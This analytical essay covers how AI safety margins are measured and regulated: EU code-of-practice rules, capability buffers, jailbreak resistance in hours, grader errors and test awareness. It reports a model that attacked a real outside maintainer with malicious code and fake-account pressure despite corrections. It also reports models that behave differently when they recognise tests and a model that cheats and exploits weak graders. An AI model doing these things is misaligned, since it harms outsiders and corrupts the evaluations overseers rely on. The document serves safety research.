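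The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives the report almost in full. Under Measure 10.2, companies publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. The summary must describe the results of the assessment and the safeguards in general terms, but the measure doesn't mention margins, so a company may have given the AI Office a figure that its public summary leaves out.

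METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a template to help companies draft the safety framework that the code requires. The template calls for "appropriate safety margins", repeating the code's wording, which does not specify how large the margins should be.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff a few days before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

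The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. The office can use such requests to ask how a company arrived at its margin. If it thinks the margin is too small, it will have to argue over what "appropriate" means with companies that know far more about their own models than it does.

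### Buffers before capability thresholds

Some developers set their own margins before the code existed. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, measured its margin in effective compute, meaning the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The company planned to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase. It aimed to set the warning line so that a model just below it would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Effective compute would grow fourfold before the next test, which left a safety margin of about 1.5 times.

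Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) planned tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and promised an adequate buffer without giving its size. A buffer in effective compute is easy to check, but it relies on capabilities growing fairly steadily with compute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

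Anthropic still has an early warning threshold for AI that automates research and development, but it has changed the consequences of crossing a threshold. Version 3 of its policy, from February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if the company can't show that the risk is under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the critic Nathan Calvin counts this against the company, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A buffer protects the public only if the company uses the extra time to act.

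It can also be hard to tell whether a model is still inside the buffer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR had extensive non-public data for this review, so limited access does not fully explain the uncertainty.

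### Low risk because of limited capability

In engineering terms, a model's dangerous abilities are the load and its safeguards are the strength. A footbridge can be safe because it is strong or just because few people use it, in which case it stops being safe when a crowd arrives.

Anthropic argues in its August report that the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, is low. It says that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because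 of safeguards or alignment training.

Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

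The verdict would also be "low" if it rested on strong safeguards instead of limited capability, but the two cases call for different precautions. A margin based on limited capability shrinks with each more capable model, even if the safeguards stay equally good. Developers who rely on such a margin need to know how fast it is shrinking.

In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR considered Anthropic's own evidence inadequate, including a small survey about use of the model in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields. Six months later, METR thought that newer models might have crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic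 had revised the threshold in the meantime, so the two judgements are not directly comparable, but it had clearly become harder to argue that the risk was low because the models could not do such research.

### A proposed limit on capability

If safety depends on limited capability, developers could agree to limit how capable their models become. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their models may exceed human ability. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the limits would change over time, and that a company would have to show its safeguards were adequate before it exceeded a limit.

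Such a limit needs a scale. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each word that came next. If p is always 1/20, the perplexity is 20, and the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely words. Better prediction means lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum perplexity, and a model's margin would be how far its perplexity is above that minimum. Perplexity takes little computation and, unlike a test score, has no obvious best value that models soon reach.

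Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes models capable. A model that can use a web browser or work on a problem for hours can do more than one that can't, even if both predict text equally well.

Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. Suppose a model always has two candidates for the next word and gives the right one a probability of 0.8. Its perplexity is 1/0.8, or 1.25. If the developer averages the model's probabilities with 50/50 odds, the right word's probability falls to 0.65 and the perplexity rises to 1.54. The model now appears weaker, but it still prefers the same word each time, so at temperature 0 it writes the same text.

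Kaplan's remaining objection is that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company at the limit could continue to advance. Like pixel distance for image classifiers, perplexity is easy to calculate but only loosely connected to the danger. These objections are strong reasons not to use perplexity alone. They don't rule out a limit based on several measures, though companies would then have to agree on how to weigh them.

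### The case for verdicts

A company that measures its safety margins still has to decide whether to release the model. Measure 4.2 makes this a yes-or-no decision, since signatories may proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. To use a score, such as 44 on some scale, they need a rule for turning it into that decision.

Rules also work better with clear thresholds. A company that risks a fine of 3% of its turnover should be able to find out beforehand what counts as a violation, and a small regulator can check a clear requirement more easily than a long technical argument. With a graded score, developers can bargain. If the customary margin is ten points and a new model has nine, its developer will argue that the difference is within measurement error, especially when a competitor is about to release a similar model. If the regulator accepts nine, the next developer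 may ask for eight.

These are good arguments against requiring a margin without specifying its size, as the code does now. They are weaker arguments against measuring margins, because a regulator can set a threshold on a margin, as the US nuclear regulator does for reactors. An equivalent rule for a language model might permit release only if a specified team of experts, with specified access, fails to find a universal jailbreak within 40 hours. If the experts take 200 hours to find one in one model and 45 hours in its successor, both models pass, but the regulator can see that most of the margin has gone.

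Companies would bargain over the choice of experts and the number of hours, just as they can now dispute whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. But they would bargain before the test, when nobody knows which models will pass.

Choosing a minimum margin is harder. American engineers set their snow-load factor too low for Baltimore even though they had snow records. Regulators have no comparable record of AI disasters, and a badly chosen minimum could give companies a reason to stop improving their safeguards once they reach it. The code says that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge", which is a fair reason for not setting a minimum in 2025 but a weaker one for not requiring developers to state their margins in a unit. If every Model Report gave its margins in hours, dollars or test scores, along with the method used, the six-monthly updates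 would soon give the AI Office the data to choose a minimum.

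## What must be specified before a margin for model behaviour means anything

A figure of 40 hours in a Model Report would mean little to the AI Office unless the company also stated what held up for 40 hours and against what. Ecologists had the same problem when "resilience" became a popular word. In *From Metaphor to Measurement*, Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001) argue that nobody can measure resilience before specifying "resilience of what to what", meaning the state that should persist and the disturbances it should survive.

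They also ask for a time scale. Iron axes probably helped early farming societies persist by letting farmers clear more forest and grow more food. Once too little forest remained, leaving fields fallow no longer restored the soil, so the axes had raised resilience at first but lowered it later.

### The ten cases side by side

| Case | System or state | Disturbance | Unit of the margin | Failure |
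|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakes | Clear water | Phosphorus, storms | Grams of phosphorus per square metre, or recovery rate per day | The water turns murky and stays murky |
| Power grids | Generators turning in step | Pushes to angles and frequencies | Share of pushes survived, or size of the smallest fatal push | The grid does not return to step |
| Buildings and reactors | A structure, a component or a hospital's service | Snow, earthquakes | Standard deviations, g, or percent-days of lost service | Load exceeds strength, or service falls too low |
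| Image classifiers | The label of one picture | Changes to the pixels | L2 or L∞ distance | A wrong label |
| Automatic braking and robots | One drive or one household task | Traffic, road pictures, changed objects and instructions | Metres, or severity from 0 to 1 | A collision, or performance below fixed limits |
| Repeated prompts | The answers to a set of prompts | Choice of prompt, random choice of words | Failures per answer | A harmful answer |
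| Jailbreaks | A model with its safeguards | An attacker's prompts | Hours or dollars | Help with most harmful requests of a kind |
| Open-weight models | The weights | Random changes, fine-tuning | Relative size of the change, training steps or computing time | The model complies, or a removed ability returns |
| Retraining after misalignment | The weights | Training on bad examples | Steps of good training until behaviour recovers | Misaligned answers |
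| EU code of practice | A company's finding that a risk is acceptable | Later improvements, weak tests, defeated safeguards | The company chooses | The risk is unacceptable |

The hours of work it takes to jailbreak a model depend on the attacker as well as the model, whereas grams and metres mean the same thing to every tester.

The lake margin also has a theory behind it. Carpenter and colleagues define the resilience of clear water as the size of the phosphorus pulse that would tip the lake into the murky state. Resilience ranges from infinite, when the sediment holds little phosphorus, to zero, when it holds a lot. Phosphorus in the surrounding farmland reduces the pulse the lake can absorb without tipping and makes large pulses more likely. Because farmland phosphorus is also easy to measure, Carpenter and colleagues suggest it as a stand-in for resilience. Testers of language models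 have no routine measurement that a known mechanism links to failure in this way.

### What can move and return

Unlike a storm, which changes the state of a lake, a hostile prompt leaves a deployed model's weights unchanged, so the weights have nothing to recover from.

The conversation does change. After each turn it consists of

history after turn t = history after turn t − 1, plus prompt t and reply t

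The model computes each reply from the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the history as a state that can cross a boundary between refusing and complying. They kept the last request the same and changed what came before it. When they shuffled the earlier turns, the model complied much less often, although the content was the same. Inserting a refusal into the history also reduced compliance, so one refusal makes the next more likely.

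It is less certain how much of the danger lies in the conversation history. When Li and colleagues removed the accumulated history in tests on Llama 3 8B, the failure rate fell by about a quarter from 94%, so most of the failures didn't depend on it. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025. They also pushed conversations across the boundary without testing whether they came back. To measure a basin's size, a tester would have to stop the pressure, send a plain harmful request and see whether the model refuses again.

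Measuring a model's internal activations might show how much margin remains in a conversation. Li and colleagues measured how strongly the activations of Llama 3 8B pointed in a direction associated with refusal. The reading was 2.35 for a plain harmful request. It fell to 0.13 after one turn of their test conversation and to about zero by the third. But harmless technical discussions and creative writing also have low readings, so an alarm based on this number alone would constantly go off for harmless conversations.

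Agents on long tasks carry a different kind of state, a summary that replaces their history when it gets too long. Such a summary played a part in an incident in July 2026, when UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Mythos 5 instead submitted malicious code to a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

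Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for UK AISI in a simulation. They edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with 16 edits. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The attack had become a resilient bad state. The number of corrections needed to end it is a kind of recovery margin, which a tester who only asked questions would have put at about four edits.

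### The developer's whole system

The public cares more about whether harm results than about any one conversation. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out that safety makes sense only for a system in an environment. The US aviation authority certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but it certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby say that complex systems can fail because the system boundary was drawn too narrowly, around just the equipment or the algorithm.

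Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in the July incident, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did then, and Anthropic's safeguards against hacking were off. UK AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default. The same model would now have to get past more barriers to reach anyone outside the test, so the margin of the whole system has grown even though the model's has not.

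Recovery time also has a clear meaning for the whole system, as the time from the first harmful action until someone has noticed it, stopped the model and repaired the damage. But recovery can depend on outside help. Carpenter and colleagues describe regions that survive a drought only because the state sends aid, and if many regions need aid at once, the state itself may be at risk. Similarly, a team of human reviewers that can handle one misbehaving agent may be unable to handle a thousand.

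A margin measured for a whole system applies only to that system. Adding a tool, loosening a monitor or putting fewer staff on the night shift can change it. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the developer of a general-purpose model typically doesn't know where it will be used. The developer can measure the model with its standard safeguards, but each company that builds a product on it has to measure the rest of the system.

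### Distance between texts

Distance to failure needs a unit, but text has no natural one. The simplest choice is to count the words that someone would have to add, delete or replace. For example, if an agent's instructions contain the sentence "Never delete the backup files", removing "Never" counts as a change of one word.

| New sentence | Word changes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Always delete the backup files" | 1 | Reversed |
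| "Keep all saved copies" | 5 | Nearly the same |

The dangerous change is the smaller one by this count. A program can instead convert each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure the angle between two lists. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists, so this measure handles rewording better. But a sentence and its opposite are about the same subject, so their embeddings are often close together.

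Even a perfect measure of differences in meaning would not be enough, because a model's behaviour can also depend on form. In the experiments on conditional misalignment, a harmless instruction to format answers as Python strings brought back misaligned answers, even though the questions were unchanged. Counting edits to a summary has the same weakness as counting words, because the count doesn't reflect how much each change affects behaviour. In the replay of the July incident, one explicit section did more to stop Mythos 5 than sixteen pieces of evidence.

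Testers can avoid the problem by using a quantity they control, such as the number of attempts, the hours of work or the share of tool calls that fail. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies of language model evaluation and finds that organisations differ in their assumptions about the attacker, the number of attempts they allow and the graders they use, which makes models hard to compare. It recommends fixing the number of attempts before the test. This makes two results comparable if the attackers are equally good, but it doesn't let testers convert one kind of effort into another. Nobody can say whether a model that withstands 1,000 automated attempts is safer than one that withstands an expert for ten hours.

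### Where failure begins

Harmful answers can be vague, partly wrong or dangerously complete, so anyone measuring a margin must specify which ones count as failures. Li and colleagues graded answers from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a failure. If they had also counted a 4, each model's measured distance to failure would have been the same or shorter, even though its behaviour was unchanged.

An agent can also go part of the way towards a harmful act. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how far each went towards attacking an outsider. They also classified the reasons stated in the models' written reasoning for not carrying out the attack.

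| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
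| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

If failure means attempting to deliver an attack, neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 fails in any run. If it means developing and testing an attack on an outsider, GPT-5.5 fails in some runs and Opus 5.5 in none. GPT-5.5 also held back mainly for practical reasons, such as obstacles it met or expected, so it might attack where attacking is easier. The researchers call the classification of reasons indicative because many runs contained a mixture, but it still provides information that the zero counts don't.

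Graders make mistakes wherever the boundary is. If human checkers have measured how often a grader errs, a tester can correct for it:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

FAR.AI's grader had a false-alarm rate of 2.3% and a miss rate of 23.6%. If such a grader flags 5% of a model's answers, the failure rate corrected for these errors is 0.027/0.741, or 3.6%. If it flags 2%, the formula gives a negative number, because false alarms alone could account for every flag. The correction therefore stops working when failures are rare, as they should be in a safe model. It also assumes that the grader errs equally often on every model's answers. UK AISI has published a statistical framework for assessing an AI grader's reliability in the same analysis as the main result.

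Statistics can't determine how much harm counts as failure. A tester can report the margin at several boundaries, for example the hours until a model gives any harmful detail and the hours until it gives complete instructions. Regulators and developers still have to agree on which boundary should determine whether the model is released.

### How an average hides the nearest failure

Suppose experts measure how many hours two models withstand attack in four subjects.

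| | Cyber | Biology | Chemistry | Manipulation | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Model B | 2 | 50 | 54 | 54 | 40 | 2 |

The averages are equal, but anyone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only two hours with model B. Its larger margin in chemistry does nothing to prevent that. The natural remedy is to report the lowest margin next to the average, as engineers do for a reactor.

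The lowest value falls as testers look harder, so if two testers examine the same model, the more careful one will probably report the smaller margin. Fixing the number of prompts in advance makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't reveal weak spots that both testers missed.

Taking the minimum of margins in different units also makes no sense. Ulurmak and Kurban argue for reporting a model's abilities, its robustness and its developer's openness separately rather than as one safety score. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Assessing resilience* (2015) made a similar point earlier, cautioning that reducing resilience to a few measurements can block deeper understanding, and that many attempts to measure it have little to do with resilience. A short table of margins is harder to put in a headline than a single score, but it shows readers where a model is weak.

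### Models that recognise a test

A language model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. If it recognises a simulation, or mistakes real targets for part of an exercise, it may do things it would not do in real use, which makes the margin look too small. It may also behave unusually well because it realises that testers are checking its conduct, which makes the margin look too large.

UK AISI's October findings contain both problems. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate of attempted attacks may not carry over to real systems, although the attacks were still outside its instructions. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models attacked far less but suspected such a test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better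 alignment.

Anthropic reported in September that biased reasoning, in which a model reasons its way to the conclusion that its targets are simulated, had decreased across its models over time. It hypothesizes that changes in training caused the decrease. Both explanations could be partly right, and the attack rates alone can't separate them.

A model's behaviour in a test seems to depend more on what it is told the test measures than on whether it is told that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, in one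 direction if the description was correct and in the opposite direction if it was wrong.

A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) points to the same conclusion. Two Claude models were given a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The line names what the test measures, so this result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. It comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the US level in a few months.

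A tester can discount the runs in which a model recognised the test. Suppose 300 runs produce no failures, which by the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. If the model recognised the test in 90% of them, only 30 runs are informative, and the bound rises to about 10%. This assumes that the tester can tell which runs to discount. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned an alignment test during its runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified one in 45% of its answers. The model may have recognised the test during the runs without writing that down, or the question may have prompted the answer.

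Comparing test behaviour with real use is a better check, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between them. This works for everyday decisions, which provide many examples, but not for rare disasters, because even one would be unacceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model believed that nothing was real. Such a belief can be wrong, as when Mythos 5 described its real target as simulated.

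All of these checks become weaker if models reveal less in their written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are already weakening.

### Margins as training targets

Sobkowicz (2026) quotes Goodhart's law in *Below the Surface*: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". He applies it to science, where researchers judged by their number of papers split their results into smaller papers. If regulators or customers reward a large safety margin, developers will train and select models to get one.

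Choosing the version of a model with the best result inflates the measured margin, even if everyone is honest. Suppose a developer has 20 versions that all withstand experts for 10 hours on average, and luck gives each measurement a standard deviation of 3 hours. The best of the 20 results will be about 15.6 hours on average. If the developer releases that version and publishes its result, it overstates the margin by more than half. Measuring the chosen version again, with new attackers, removes this error.

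Training towards the test is harder to correct for, because it changes the model. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark of tempting shortcuts that peralice helps to build, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, and peralice's impression is that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. The improvement seems to be limited to traps that are easy to recognise. It is unknown whether training on similar traps caused this.

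A margin can rise without any gain in safety, as when a classifier's gradient is masked or someone rescales a model's weights to slow relearning. It can also rise because the system has become stronger. Developers who used adversarial training were also training towards a target, and their classifiers held up when outsiders attacked them. Margins are therefore still worth measuring despite Goodhart's law, but they should be checked with a method that the developer did not train against.

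The usual approach is to keep part of the test secret and have an independent team run it. Ulurmak and Kurban also call for tests that change over time and for results tied to a fixed version of the model. But outsiders can't check a secret test, and developers learn a little about it from every result they receive. If the testers replace it each year, they can no longer tell whether a higher margin comes from a safer model or an easier test. They can keep some old items for comparison, but developers have had the longest time to learn those.
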